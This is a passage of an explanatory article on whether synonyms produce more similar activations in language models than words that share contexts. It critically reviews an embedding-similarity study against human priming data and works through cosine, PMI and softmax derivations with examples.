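# Do synonyms produce more similar activations in language models than words that share contexts?

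## Synonyms, shared contexts and activations: what is being compared

A large language model is a neural network that learns from a very large body of text to predict the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. While it processes a word, it computes long lists of numbers called activations, and researchers can compare two words by comparing their activations. Some papers report that synonyms, such as "car" and "automobile", produce more similar activations than words that merely occur in the same contexts. The underlying question, which is older than language models, is whether a system that learns from text alone arranges words by their meanings or only by the contexts they occur in.

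The answer matters to anyone who uses a model's activations to tell what a text is about. Suppose an engineer records the activations that "poisonous" produces and uses them to flag text about poison. If words with similar meanings produce similar activations, "toxic" should be flagged as well. If words that share contexts produce similar activations, "edible" may also be flagged, since "edible" and "poisonous" both appear in sentences about mushrooms and berries.

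### How a model turns a word into numbers

A model first cuts text into tokens, each of them a word or a piece of one. For every token it looks up a vector, an ordered list of numbers, in a table called the embedding matrix. The vector then passes through a stack of layers; Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, give 12 to 96 or more as the usual range. The vector that the model holds for a token after a given layer is that token's hidden state. Leaving out some rescaling, each layer's work is an addition, which *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (2026) sets out as follows:

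new hidden state = old hidden state + attention output + feed-forward output

Attention moves information between positions in the text. In "I walked along the pond, and noticed one of the trees along the bank", an example from Jurafsky and Martin, attention lets "pond" alter the hidden state of "bank", making it different from that of "bank" in a sentence about loans. In models that process text from left to right, only earlier words can have this effect. The feed-forward part, also known as the MLP, processes each token's vector separately. It typically holds about two-thirds of a model's parameters, according to *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (2026).

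The feed-forward part consists of neurons. Each has a list of input weights as long as the hidden state. The model multiplies the two lists number by number, adds up the products and passes the sum through a fixed non-linear function. The result is one number, the neuron's activation for that token. In the notation of *Interpreting Narrative Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026), slightly simplified, neuron *j* has the activation

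aⱼ = f(h · wⱼ)

where h is the vector that arrives from the attention step, wⱼ holds the neuron's input weights and f is the non-linear function. Many current models multiply this number by a second weighted sum, which still leaves one number per neuron per token. Every neuron also has output weights. The model scales them by the activation and adds them to the hidden state, and for this reason *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of interpretability methods, treats a neuron as a pair: a "key" that detects a pattern and a "value" that it writes back.

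"The activations of a word" can mean the hidden state after a layer or the activations of the neurons inside that layer, which are vectors of different lengths. The original transformer had 512 numbers in a hidden state and 2,048 neurons in each layer's feed-forward part. When a word spans several tokens, researchers must also choose how to represent it. *Interpreting Narrative Mechanisms* averages neuron activations over the tokens, and Cao, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Relation Geometry in Semantic Space of Language Models*, do the same with the vectors of word pieces.

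"Embedding" is an even looser term. Inside a language model, it usually means the input vector, a token's entry in the embedding matrix, which is the same wherever the token occurs. Static word vectors are older. Word2vec, for instance, trains a small classifier to distinguish words that occur near a target word from words drawn at random, then keeps the classifier's weights as one fixed vector per word. Separate embedding models are networks that turn a whole phrase or document into a single vector, mostly for search. A finding about one of these may not hold for the others. For example, "bank" has the same input vector or static vector whether it means a riverbank or a financial institution, but its hidden states can differ between the two senses.

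### Measuring how alike two vectors are

The usual measure is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

cos(v, w) = (v₁w₁ + v₂w₂ + … + vₙwₙ) / (|v| × |w|)

Here |v| is the length of v, the square root of v₁² + v₂² + … + vₙ². The cosine is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. When the numbers are raw counts, frequent words tend to have longer vectors, and dividing by the lengths keeps these words from looking similar to everything.

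Jurafsky and Martin give an example in which each word's vector has three numbers, which count how often "pie", "data" and "computer" appear near that word in Wikipedia.

| | pie | data | computer |
|---|---|---|---|
| cherry | 442 | 8 | 2 |
| digital | 5 | 1,683 | 1,670 |
| information | 5 | 3,982 | 3,325 |

For "cherry" and "information", the numerator is 442×5 + 8×3,982 + 2×3,325 = 40,716. The vectors' lengths are about 442 and 5,188, so the cosine is 40,716 / (442 × 5,188), or 0.018. For "digital" and "information" the cosine is 0.996, even though the "information" vector is more than twice as long as the "digital" vector. The calculation is the same for vectors of several thousand activations.

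"Digital" and "information" are not synonyms, or even the same part of speech. Their cosine is nearly perfect because only three neighbours are counted, whereas a real count would use tens of thousands. But the example shows that two words can have a high cosine because they appear in similar contexts, even when their meanings differ.

### What counts as a synonym

Jurafsky and Martin formally define two words as synonyms if either can replace the other in any sentence without changing the situations in which the sentence would be true. "Car" and "automobile" nearly meet this definition, as do "water" and "H2O". But "H2O" would look odd in a hiking guide, and many linguists hold that any difference in form brings some difference in meaning.

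A stricter standard would also require the swap to leave the effect on the reader unchanged. Such synonymy, "if it exists at all, is quite rare", according to *Near-Synonymy and Lexical Choice* (Edmonds and Hirst, 2002). One of the two words tends to fall out of use or pick up a nuance of its own. The exceptions are mostly dialect and technical words, such as "groundhog" and "woodchuck". Ordinary synonyms are near-synonyms, which differ in formality ("drunk", "inebriated"), in the speaker's attitude ("skinny", "slim") or in emphasis ("enemy", "foe"). Some differ only in the words they combine with. Edmonds and Hirst accept "a daunting task" but think "a daunting job" sounds wrong, and they regard such restrictions as independent of what the words mean.

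Synonyms also differ in frequency and secondary senses. "Dromedary" is much rarer than "camel". "Couch" can mean the same as "sofa", but it is also a verb, and a model given the word alone has no context to rule the verb out. Any comparison of synonyms' activations is therefore between words that share a main sense but differ in much else.

Synonymy is the highest degree of similarity, which is distinct from relatedness. Cups and mugs are similar. Coffee and cups are related but have almost nothing in common, since one is a drink and the other a solid object. *SimLex-999* (Hill, Reichart and Korhonen, 2014) makes the same distinction with car and bike, which are similar because they share wheels and a function, and car and petrol, which are related because people encounter them together.

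Psychologists measure association by giving people a cue word and asking for the first word that comes to mind. Hill and colleagues took over 72,000 word pairs collected this way and compared the strength of each association with a similarity score based on how close the two words are in WordNet, a dictionary that arranges words in a hierarchy of categories. The two measures correlated at 0.65, but more than a tenth of the associated pairs, including "refrigerator" and "food", scored below 0.25 for similarity on a scale from 0 to 1. Pairs that are similar but hardly associated are harder to find. Hill and colleagues give the example of a common word and a rare synonym, "camel" and "dromedary". Because the correlation is so strong, pairs chosen without regard to the distinction will mostly confound similarity with association, so researchers have to select pairs deliberately to separate the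 two.

### Two ways of sharing a context

"Words that share contexts" can mean two things, and the table of counts above shows both. Co-occurrence means that two words appear near each other, as "cherry" and "pie" do 442 times in the first row. Distributional similarity means that two words appear near the same other words, whether or not they appear near each other. The table shows this in the similar rows for "digital" and "information".

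Linguists distinguish syntagmatic from paradigmatic relations between words, a distinction that Sahlgren (2008), in *The distributional hypothesis*, traces to Ferdinand de Saussure, the founder of structural linguistics. Words that combine are syntagmatically related, as in "hermetically sealed", where "hermetically" hardly ever appears without "sealed". Words that could replace each other are paradigmatically related, like "splendid" and "wonderful" in "to have a splendid time in Rome". Others call these relations first-order and second-order co-occurrence, so "wrote" is a first-order associate of "book" and a second-order associate of "said".

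Sahlgren built two models from the same ten million words of English school texts and looked up the neighbours of "knife" in each. The model that recorded which words appear in the same passages of about 150 words returned "cut" and "blade", along with Noni and Nimuk, a boy and his dog from a story in which a knife plays a key role. The model that compared words by the two words on either side of them returned "hammer", "shovel" and "pencil". "Spoon" appeared in both lists, so two words can be related in both ways, although Sahlgren reports that the overall overlap between such models is very small.

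The number of surrounding words counted as context also affects which words have similar vectors. Jurafsky and Martin cite an experiment with static vectors for "Hogwarts", the school in the Harry Potter books. When training used two words on each side as context, the nearest neighbours were other fictional schools, such as Sunnydale. With five words on each side, they were words from the same story, "Dumbledore" and "Malfoy". A wider window thus makes distributional similarity more like sharing a topic. This effect may not be general, since Hill and colleagues found no evidence that narrower windows helped the models they tested capture similarity.

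### The distributional hypothesis

The distributional hypothesis links a word's meaning to its surroundings, and its usual source is Harris (1954), *Distributional Structure*. Harris defines a word's distribution as the sum of all its environments, where an environment is the other elements the word occurs with, each in its position. The central claim is that "difference of meaning correlates with difference of distribution".

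Harris's example is "oculist", an old word for an eye-doctor. As a collection of sentences grows, "oculist" and "eye-doctor" turn up in almost the same environments. "Lawyer" shares some of these, but it seldom occurs in sentences such as "The same lawyer has examined my eyes for twenty years." Harris considers how often each word occurs in an environment, regardless of whether the sentence is true. The amount of difference in environments then corresponds roughly to the amount of difference in meaning. Harris credits the pair of words to the philosopher Y. Bar-Hillel, who doubted that anyone could establish distributional correlates of meaning differences.

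The British linguist J. R. Firth wrote in 1957 that "you shall know a word by the company it keeps". Textbooks usually cite Firth and Harris together, but Brunila and LaViolette, in *What company do words keep?*, reread the originals and found two theories of meaning that diverge in many ways. One is confined to linguistic forms, while the other includes context beyond the neighbouring words. Firth's slogan is also ambiguous in a way that matters here. Taken literally, a word's company is the words it co-occurs with, whereas Harris compares the whole sets of environments in which words occur.

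### Why synonyms are a poor contrast to shared contexts

Harris goes beyond correlating meaning with distribution and defines synonyms as words that have "almost identical environments except chiefly for sentences which contain both". On that definition, synonyms can't be contrasted with words that share contexts, because they are the words that share contexts most completely. Sahlgren accepts this consequence and argues that a distributional model needs to account only for the meanings in the text. Someone who thinks that meaning also involves things in the world, or ideas in the head, will want to know whether a model's similarities follow that kind of meaning when words are similar in distribution but not in meaning, or the reverse.

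Words that share contexts are often not synonyms. Accettulli Huber, Correia and colleagues (2022) point out in *Permutation invariant matrix statistics and computational language tasks* that words in almost any semantic relation occur in the context of the same words, such as "tea" and "coffee", or "boy" and "girl". On one theory they describe, antonyms share every property except one, and anything that can be good, such as news, can also be bad. Antonyms also occur together in patterns like "X or Y" and "X as opposed to Y", so they can share contexts both by appearing with the same words and by appearing with each other. Cao and colleagues observe that, beyond synonymy, Harris never set out systematically how differences in distribution map onto other relations of meaning, and they leave open how well language models can learn such relations from distribution alone.

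The main types of word pair line up as follows. The entries are tendencies, and individual pairs depart from them.

| Type of pair | Examples | Same meaning? | Similar distribution? | Co-occurrence? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synonyms | car / automobile, oculist / eye-doctor | Nearly | Yes, apart from register and secondary senses | Sometimes; a writer often picks one |
| Antonyms | good / bad, hot / cold | No: opposed on one feature, alike on the rest | Yes | Often |
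| Members of one category | cat / dog, tea / coffee | No, but similar | Largely | Often |
| Words from one familiar scene | coffee / cup, scalpel / surgeon | No | Weakly; more so with a wide window | Yes |
| Words from a common phrase | hermetically / sealed, gravy / boat | No | No | Yes, side by side |
| Unrelated words | cat / coffee, hole / agreement | No | Hardly | By chance |

Synonyms are closer in both meaning and distribution than pairs such as "coffee" and "cup" or "gravy" and "boat". If a study compares synonyms with such pairs and finds that the synonyms produce more similar activations, a model that had learned only which words fit the same positions in a sentence could have produced that result. Antonyms and members of the same category are more informative comparisons because their distributions are similar but their meanings differ. If "car" and "automobile" produce more similar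 activations than "good" and "bad", and the two pairs are about equally close in distribution, then distribution as the researcher measured it cannot explain the difference.

This comparison is limited because "good" and "bad" appear in similar but not identical contexts, and a large model may pick up differences that a count of neighbouring words misses. Pairs such as "camel" and "dromedary" or "water" and "H2O" provide the opposite test, since their meanings are nearly the same but their frequency or register differs. Their activations should be more similar if the model represents meaning than if it tracks which words appear nearby.

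## The word-pair study behind the claim

The claim comes from the literature review in *Polysemy of Synthetic Neurons*. In a passage about the feed-forward part of language models, Pichat, Pogrund and colleagues (2025) write that "synonyms produce more similar neuronal activations" than words that only occur in the same contexts. They give this as an example of how activations reflect closeness in meaning more accurately than co-occurrence does. They did not test the claim in their own experiments on neurons, and they support it with a single reference, *Overlap in meaning is a stronger predictor of semantic activation in GPT-3* (Digutsch and Kosinski, 2023).

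Digutsch and Kosinski sent single words to one of OpenAI's embedding models and computed the cosine similarity between the resulting vectors. They did not measure any neurons. The "semantic activation" in their title is a term from memory research for the way exposure to one word makes other words easier to process and retrieve. They used the same term for the cosine similarity so that they could compare the model with people. A reader who knows "activation" as the output of a neuron could easily think the title describes a finding about neurons, and that may be how the claim arose.

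The output vector depends on the neurons that helped compute it, but it doesn't show how active each one was. Two words could activate quite different neurons in the early layers and still end up with similar vectors. So the study can show, at most, how similar one embedding model's vectors are for synonyms compared with other word pairs.

### Semantic priming and the lexical decision task

Psychologists measure semantic activation in people through priming. In a lexical decision task, a person sees a word (the prime) and then a string of letters (the target), and presses a key to indicate whether the target is a real word. People tend to recognise "lemon" faster after "lime" than after "tourist". One common explanation is that reading "lime" activates related words in memory, so "lemon" needs less processing when it appears.

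Digutsch and Kosinski took their human data from a public database that Hutchison, Balota and colleagues (2013) describe in *The semantic priming project*. In each trial, the prime appeared in capitals for 150 milliseconds. A blank screen followed for 50 or 1,050 milliseconds, and then the target appeared in lower case. Half of the targets were non-words, which Hutchison and colleagues made by changing one or two letters of a real word. The effects are small, and with the 50-millisecond gap, people took 658 milliseconds on average to respond after a strongly associated prime and 687 after an unrelated one.

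The related primes all come from free association, in which people give their first response to a cue word. For the target "lemon", the first-associate prime is "lime", because "lemon" is the most common response to "lime". The other-associate prime is "sour", because some people respond to it with "lemon" but more people respond with something else. Hutchison and colleagues shuffled the same primes and targets to make unrelated pairs such as "tourist" and "lemon".

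Digutsch and Kosinski report 6,646 lexical decision tasks and 768 students. The first number must be a count of word pairs, because the database has 1,661 targets with four primes each (two related and two unrelated), or 6,644 pairs. Only 512 of the 768 students made lexical decisions, while the other 256 read the targets aloud.

Digutsch and Kosinski used text-embedding-ada-002, then OpenAI's newest embedding engine, which returns 1,536 numbers for any text. They describe it as an engine of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. They considered giving GPT-3 the prime and recording the probability it assigned to the target as the next word. But a lexical decision does not involve completing a phrase, and they found that punctuation alone changed the result. The log probability of "race" was −10.27 in "car race", −9.29 in "car, race" and −6.52 in "car-race". Using the cosine avoids this problem,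 but the results then describe a tool for comparing texts rather than a model that writes them.

### How the pair types scored

Digutsch and Kosinski first compared the three kinds of prime. First associates scored highest in both the model and the people, followed by other associates and then unrelated words. The kind of prime explained 29.22% of the variance in the model's scores but only 3.12% in people's. Digutsch and Kosinski expected such a gap because a cosine measures the model directly, while response times also reflect inattention and fatigue.

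The order of the three conditions is weak evidence on whether the model tracks meaning or context, because a method that uses only counts of words in passages produces the same order. That method is latent semantic analysis (LSA), which dates from the 1990s and compares words by the passages in which they appear. Hutchison and colleagues list an LSA cosine for every pair, and these average 0.39 for first associates, 0.29 for other associates and 0.09 for unrelated pairs.

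The evidence on synonyms comes from the second analysis, which divides the pairs into 12 types. Digutsch and Kosinski give each type's average score as a percentile. The table shows the four highest-scoring types and the three lowest, with examples from Hutchison and colleagues.

| Type of pair | Example | Percentile in the model |
|---|---|---|
| Things from one scene or event ("script" pairs) | restaurant / wine | 68 |
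| Antonyms | hot / cold | 68 |
| Members of one category | table / chair | 63 |
| Synonyms | frigid / cold | 62 |
| Words of a phrase, in reverse order | wanted / help | 30 |
| Words of a phrase, in order | help / wanted | 29 |
| Actions | scrub / dishes | 28 |

In people, the type of pair made little difference. Digutsch and Kosinski conclude that similarity of meaning drives the model's scores more than co-occurrence does. They reason that antonyms, synonyms and members of one category share many features of meaning and seldom occur together, whereas the words of a phrase share little meaning and often occur together. In a later analysis they turn this contrast into two averages:

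- similar in meaning: (68 + 62 + 63) / 3 = 64.3
- associated: (30 + 29) / 2 = 29.5

The gap of almost 35 points is large. Phrase pairs also score very low. "Mountain" and "top" scored 0.98 standard deviations below the mean of all pairs, including unrelated ones. Frequent use side by side evidently does little to make two words' vectors similar in this model.

### Which rivals synonyms beat

Neither average includes the scene pairs, which tie for the highest score. "Restaurant" and "wine" don't mean similar things. Hutchison and colleagues define the type as two objects that people commonly find in the same scene or event, so these are words that belong together and that one would expect to meet in the same texts. If scene pairs count as associated, the second average rises:

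(68 + 30 + 29) / 3 = 42.3

The gap then shrinks from 35 points to 22. Adding the action pairs, which also go together without being alike, brings the average to 38.8 and the gap to about 26. A gap remains either way, but only because the average combines one type of pair at the top of the ranking with others at the bottom. Scene pairs alone scored six points higher than synonyms. Pichat and colleagues' claim is about words that share a context of occurrence, but the study they cite is evidence against it for words that share a scene.

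The assumption that antonyms seldom occur together is also doubtful. Digutsch and Kosinski did not count how often the words in their pairs co-occur, and linguists since Justeson and Katz in 1991 have documented that antonyms favour frames such as "from X to Y", which put both words in the same sentence. If the antonyms in the study follow this pattern, the two types at the top of the table both contain words that tend to occur together, as do the phrase pairs near the bottom. Co-occurrence alone would then explain little of the ranking, but the study could no longer compare similar words that seldom occur together with associated words that often do.

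Hutchison and colleagues took every related pair from free association, which also limits what the types can show. The database includes only synonyms that people associate with each other, so a pair like "camel" and "dromedary" could enter only if one word was a known response to the other. Many pairs also belong to two types, such as "taxi" and "cab", which are synonyms and also form a phrase. The percentiles therefore compare different kinds of association, not pairs related only by meaning with pairs related only by association.

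Synonyms scored clearly higher than phrase pairs and action pairs, but not higher than antonyms, members of the same category or words from the same scene. A difference of a few points may not mean much, so it is safer to call synonyms level with these three than lower. Still, a model that represented sameness of meaning should place "frigid" and "cold" closer together than "hot" and "cold", and the averages show no sign of this.

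Distributional similarity fits most of the ranking at least as well as similarity of meaning does. "Hot" and "cold" appear in similar sentences, and so do "table" and "chair". Words that form a phrase have different roles in it, so "mountain" and "top" can seldom replace each other. The scene pairs fit less well, since "restaurant" can rarely replace "wine", but the two would count as similar if context were defined broadly, for example as the topic of a passage.

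### The comparison with people

The study's title also claims that meaning predicts activation better in GPT-3 than in humans. This claim depends on the human scores, and there is a problem with how Digutsch and Kosinski calculated them.

Researchers usually measure priming by subtracting the response time after a related prime from the response time after an unrelated one. In the data of Hutchison and colleagues, people took 881 milliseconds to recognise "abandon" after the unrelated prime "provision" and 834 after "disown", a priming effect of 46 milliseconds. People are slow to recognise "abandon" after either prime, and the subtraction removes that slowness. Digutsch and Kosinski describe standardising each person's response times and averaging them for each pair, with no subtraction. Their measure therefore gives easy words higher scores than hard ones, whatever precedes them.

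Their list of the pairs on which people and the model differ most seems to result from this. In the ten pairs that scored far lower in people than in the model, the targets include "extrovert", "characteristic" and "Britain", which appear twice each, as well as "misunderstand" and "klutz". The ten pairs that scored higher in people have targets such as "leg", "top", "go", "yes", "land" and "people", which are short, common words that readers recognise quickly after almost any other word.

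Digutsch and Kosinski say the same list confirms that the model responds more strongly than people do to synonyms and antonyms. But "quality" and "characteristic", which they class as synonyms, scored 0.70 standard deviations below average in the model. The pair is on the list because its score in people was even lower, at 6.63 below average. "Trait" and "characteristic" also scored slightly below average in the model. "England" and "Britain" scored high, but they are synonyms only in a loose sense, since Britain also includes Scotland and Wales. The pairs that scored highest in the model were "advise" and "advice" (4.00) and "introvert" and "extrovert" (3.81), and their similar spellings may have contributed.

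Digutsch and Kosinski acknowledge that the difference between people and the model could be an artefact of measuring them in different ways, because lexical decisions involve more than activation. A person may guess which word is coming, or check after seeing the target whether it goes with the prime, and neither process affects a cosine. This caveat and the missing subtraction both weaken the comparison with people, but they don't affect the model's own ranking of pair types, which doesn't depend on response times.

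### An engine built for comparing texts

The choice of model matters even for that ranking. According to OpenAI's *New and improved embedding model* (2022), text-embedding-ada-002 replaced five models for text search, text similarity and code search. OpenAI's documentation describes the distance between two of the model's vectors as a measure of how related the texts are. A useful search tool has to give similar vectors to texts on the same topic, even if they make different statements. This could be why "restaurant" and "wine" pairs scored so high.

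If OpenAI trained the engine to give related texts similar vectors, that training may explain why the vectors of synonyms are close. A model trained only to predict text might not arrange its hidden states, or its neurons' activations, in the same way.

The fourth analysis has a related weakness. Digutsch and Kosinski compared text-embedding-ada-002 with four older OpenAI engines and with earlier language models, including XLM-RoBERTa and ALBERT. They found that the newer and more complex the model, the more its scores for similar pairs exceeded those for phrase pairs. But the four older OpenAI engines have "text-similarity" in their names, whereas XLM-RoBERTa and ALBERT were trained mainly to fill in missing words. The newer models were thus also the ones built to compare texts, so the trend could reflect their purpose as much as their size or date.

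Two of the published numbers also look odd. Digutsch and Kosinski give a cosine of 0.35 for "lime" and "lemon" and −0.03 for "tourist" and "lemon", but users of text-embedding-ada-002 report much higher values. In *Why cosine_similarity between embedding vectors is always above .68*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user compares a sentence about a recession with one about tulips and gets 0.70. A participant in another thread, *Some questions about text-embedding-ada-002's embedding*, puts the usual range at about 0.7 to 1. Forum posts are weak evidence, and the users mostly compared longer texts, but a cosine near zero is hard to reconcile with their reports. The two examples may come from one of the other engines in the study. If only these examples are affected, the percentiles still hold.

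### Predicting priming from word vectors

Other researchers have tested whether the similarity of two words' vectors predicts how strongly one word primes the other. These studies bear on Digutsch and Kosinski's contrast between a model organised by meaning and people who respond more to words that occur together. If vectors that record only the contexts of words predict human priming well, matching human priming cannot show that a model represents more than context.

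The early results were mixed. Günther, Dudschig and Kaup (2016), in *Predicting Lexical Priming Effects from Distributional Semantic Similarities*, tested LSA and HAL, two methods that derive vectors from word counts. In one experiment only the HAL cosines had a significant effect on lexical decision times, and in the other both did. Rojewska (2026), in *Predicting Human Semantic Priming Using Multilingual Large Language Models*, a bachelor's thesis from Leiden University, reviews two further studies that disagree. In 2008, Hutchison and colleagues found that association strength predicted priming for 300 word pairs but LSA did not. In 2017, Mandera, Keuleers and Brysbaert used the larger database that Digutsch and Kosinski later used, and found that cosines from distributional models predicted priming at least as well as human association and feature data did.

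Noise in the human data is one reason for such disagreements. For single pairs in the Semantic Priming Project, estimates of how reliable the priming effect is range from 0.08 to 0.35, where 1 would mean perfectly repeatable. For example, the prime "disown" sped up responses to "abandon" by 46 milliseconds, as expected, but people responded 61 milliseconds more slowly after "maroon", another associated word, than after the unrelated "cure".

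Buchanan, Cuccolo and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the semantic priming effect across many languages*, collected a much larger dataset, from 25,163 participants in 19 languages. Participants judged every word in a continuous sequence, including the primes, which makes it harder to notice the pairs and guess the next word. Two Leiden theses use the English data and calculate priming by subtraction.

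Ulusal (2025), in *Semantic Priming*, compared static word vectors trained on film subtitles with lists of features that people wrote for each word, such as "stripes" and "tail" for "zebra". Ulusal calls the vectors "LLM-based", but they come from a much simpler model. The cosine similarity between word vectors correlated with priming at 0.32, compared with 0.21 for feature overlap. Adding the features to the vectors improved the predictions somewhat, so the two measures do not capture quite the same information. How strongly the words were associated did not significantly predict priming.

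Rojewska added two newer OpenAI embedding models, text-embedding-3-small and text-embedding-3-large. For each model, the predictor was the cosine similarity of the related pair minus that of the unrelated pair. The static vectors came from fastText, which learns which words occur near each other and also uses groups of letters within words.

| Predictor of English priming | Correlation with priming |
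|---|---|
| fastText vectors trained on subtitles | 0.286 |
| OpenAI's large embedding model | 0.216 |
| OpenAI's small embedding model | 0.162 |
| GPT-4o-mini's ratings of shared features | 0.076 |
| GPT-4o-mini's ratings of association | 0.055 |

fastText was also the best single predictor in Polish, where its correlation was 0.127 and neither OpenAI model's correlation reached significance. In English, fastText and the large OpenAI model each contributed something that the other lacked. But all three sets of cosines, together with the frequency and length of the target, explained only 12.5% of the variation in priming.

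The comparison between fastText and OpenAI's models is slightly uneven, because Buchanan and colleagues used the same fastText cosines to choose the related pairs. The direction of the resulting bias is unclear. Selecting pairs with high cosines narrows their range, which usually weakens a correlation, but it also leaves out any related pairs to which fastText gave low cosines. The way pairs were chosen may also explain why association strength predicted priming in 2008, when the pairs came from association data, but not in Ulusal's thesis.

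Work with other measures also shows that context does not fully explain priming. *The Primacy of Experience in Language Processing* attributes semantic priming primarily to experiential similarity, meaning how alike people's experiences of two things are. *A neurocognitive interactive activation model of semantic priming in lexical decisions* models lexical decisions using two measures derived from text: the strength of the direct association between two words and the number of associates they share. These measures roughly parallel the distinction between words that occur together and words that occur with the same other words, which the label "associative" obscures.

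The study that comes closest to examining a language model's internal activations is by Cassani and colleagues (2023), whose results Rojewska summarises. They used BERT, a language model from 2018, which produces a different vector for a word in each context. They averaged these vectors for each word and compared them with static word2vec vectors. BERT's vectors agreed better with people's explicit judgements of similarity, but the static vectors predicted priming better. How well a model's vectors match reaction times in priming experiments is therefore a poor guide to whether the model represents meaning.

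## What learning to predict words implies for synonyms

A model trained only on text has to learn about synonyms from their contexts. Suppose that in a small collection of text, "doctor", "physician" and "nurse" occur near three other words with the following frequencies.

| | patient | hospital | said |
|---|---|---|---|
| doctor | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| physician | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| nurse | 6 | 7 | 3 |

The cosine between "doctor" and "physician" is exactly 1, because each count for "doctor" is twice the count for "physician". The cosine between "doctor" and "nurse" is 96 / (10.20 × 9.70), or 0.97, so "nurse" scores almost as high as the synonym despite its different meaning.

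### Pointwise mutual information

Raw counts give a lot of weight to words like "said", which are common near everything. Pointwise mutual information (PMI) corrects for this by comparing how often two words occur together with how often they would do so by chance:

PMI(w, c) = log [ p(w, c) / (p(w) × p(c)) ]

Here p(w, c) is the share of word–neighbour pairs in the text that consist of w and c, and p(w) and p(c) are the shares that contain w and c respectively. PMI is positive for words that occur together more often than expected by chance and negative for words that occur together less often.

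Suppose the text contains 1,000 such pairs, with "patient" as the neighbour in 100, "hospital" in 100 and "said" in 800. "Doctor" appears in 16 pairs, so its PMI with "patient" is log [0.008 / (0.016 × 0.1)] = log 5, or 1.61. For "physician" it is log [0.004 / (0.008 × 0.1)], which is also log 5. The greater frequency of "doctor" cancels out, so both words have a PMI of 1.61 with "patient", 1.32 with "hospital" and −1.86 with "said". The values for "nurse" are 1.32, 1.48 and −1.45. Its cosine with "doctor" is now 0.99, so the correction does not make the two words less similar.

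Word2vec never calculates PMI, but its vectors encode it, as Levy and Goldberg showed in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization* (2014). Word2vec learns two vectors for each word, one for its role as the target and one for its role as a neighbour. Levy and Goldberg proved that training is at its optimum when

target vector of w · neighbour vector of c = PMI(w, c) − log n

where n is the number of random words that the method draws for each real neighbour. The proof assumes vectors long enough to fit every PMI value at once. Shorter vectors fit frequent pairs better than rare ones.

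The equation pairs a target vector with a neighbour vector, whereas researchers usually compare two target vectors. If "doctor" and "patient" often occur together, the target vector of "doctor" has a high product with the neighbour vector of "patient", but this does not directly imply anything about how the two words' target vectors relate. The target vectors of "doctor" and "physician", by contrast, must have the same product with every neighbour vector, so they must be identical if the neighbour vectors point in enough different directions. For words that are merely similar, Levy and Goldberg knew of no formal proof that training gives their vectors a high product.

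### Two interchangeable words as predictions

A similar argument applies to language models. After the last layer, a model multiplies the final hidden state by an output vector for each token in its vocabulary. It converts the resulting scores into probabilities with a function called the softmax:

p(w | c) = exp(h(c) · u(w)) / Z(c)

Here c is the text so far, h(c) is the final hidden state, u(w) is the output vector of w, and Z(c) is the sum of the exponentials for all tokens, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. Dividing the probabilities of two words w and v removes Z(c), and taking logarithms gives

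h(c) · (u(w) − u(v)) = log [ p(w | c) / p(v | c) ]

If w is always k times as likely as v, the right-hand side is log k in every context. The difference between the two output vectors must then have the same dot product with every final hidden state, so the vectors can differ only along a direction in which the final hidden state is the same in every context. Suppose "doctor" is always twice as likely as "physician", and the first number in every final hidden state is 1. The two output vectors can then be identical except that the first number for "doctor" is higher by log 2, or about 0.69.

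"Nurse" cannot share the vector in this way. Suppose the three columns of counts show how often each word comes next after three different openings. "Doctor" is then 1.33, 0.86 and 0.67 times as likely as "nurse", and the logarithms of these ratios are 0.29, −0.15 and −0.41. The two output vectors must differ to produce this variation across contexts, but the logarithms span only 0.69. For two unrelated words, the ratio might range from a thousand to one in some contexts to one to a thousand in others, so the logarithms would span 13.8. A model can thus predict "doctor" and "nurse" quite accurately with output vectors that are close together.

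### Two contexts that differ by a synonym

The same formula also covers synonyms in the text that the model has already read. Let c be "She called the doctor" and c′ be "She called the physician", and suppose every word is equally likely to come next after both. Setting the two probabilities equal and taking logarithms gives, for every word w,

(h(c) − h(c′)) · u(w) = log Z(c) − log Z(c′)

The right-hand side does not depend on w, so the two final hidden states can differ only in ways that shift all the scores by the same amount, which does not change the probabilities.

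In a model that reads from left to right, h(c) is also the hidden state of the last token, here "doctor". So researchers who compare the final hidden states of two words are comparing the model's predictions of what follows each word. "Mountain" makes "top" likely, so the final hidden state of "mountain" must have a high product with the output vector of "top". But the final hidden states of the two words need not be similar, since different words tend to follow them. This would fit the low score of "mountain" and "top" in Digutsch and Kosinski's study, although they used an embedding model.

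### Where the derivations stop applying

Both derivations assume that the model's probabilities are exactly right and that the words are perfectly interchangeable, which real synonyms are not. "Physician" is relatively more likely in a medical journal than in a children's story, so k varies and the model must represent the difference in register. Researchers have come closer to the ideal case by duplicating a model's vocabulary.

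The derivations also apply only to output vectors and final hidden states. In the middle layers, "doctor" and "physician" could have quite different hidden states as long as the later layers removed the difference. A single neuron could respond to one word and not the other if other neurons compensated for it.

Even in the final layer, the probabilities do not determine the cosines. Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues (2024) proved in *All or None* that when two models give identical probabilities, the parts of their internal vectors that affect the predictions must be related by an invertible linear transformation, which can rotate and stretch the space. The remaining parts can differ freely.

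Two models can make identical predictions even if the cosines between their output vectors differ. For example, if two words have the output vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1), their cosine is 0. Tripling the first number in every output vector and dividing the first number in every final hidden state by three leaves their dot products, and therefore all the probabilities, unchanged. But the two output vectors are now (3, 1) and (3, −1), with a cosine of 0.8. Identical vectors remain identical under any such transformation, so the argument that prediction leads to similar vectors is strongest for perfect synonyms. For related words that aren't synonyms, such as "doctor" and "nurse", correct predictions alone don't determine how similar the vectors will be.

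### How training chooses among possible arrangements

Many arrangements of vectors give the same predictions, so the outcome depends on which one training tends to find. Zhao, Behnia and colleagues (2024) studied this in *Implicit Geometry of Next-token Prediction*, using a simplified model in which training can adjust each context's vector freely because no network computes it.

The result depends on the words that never follow a given context. The softmax gives a word zero probability only if its score is infinitely low, so training keeps widening the gap between the scores of words that follow the context and those that don't. Matching the frequencies of the words that do follow requires only finite gaps between their scores. As training continues, these finite gaps barely affect the directions of the context vectors. Two contexts that allow the same set of next words therefore end up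 with vectors that point the same way, even if the words' frequencies differ.

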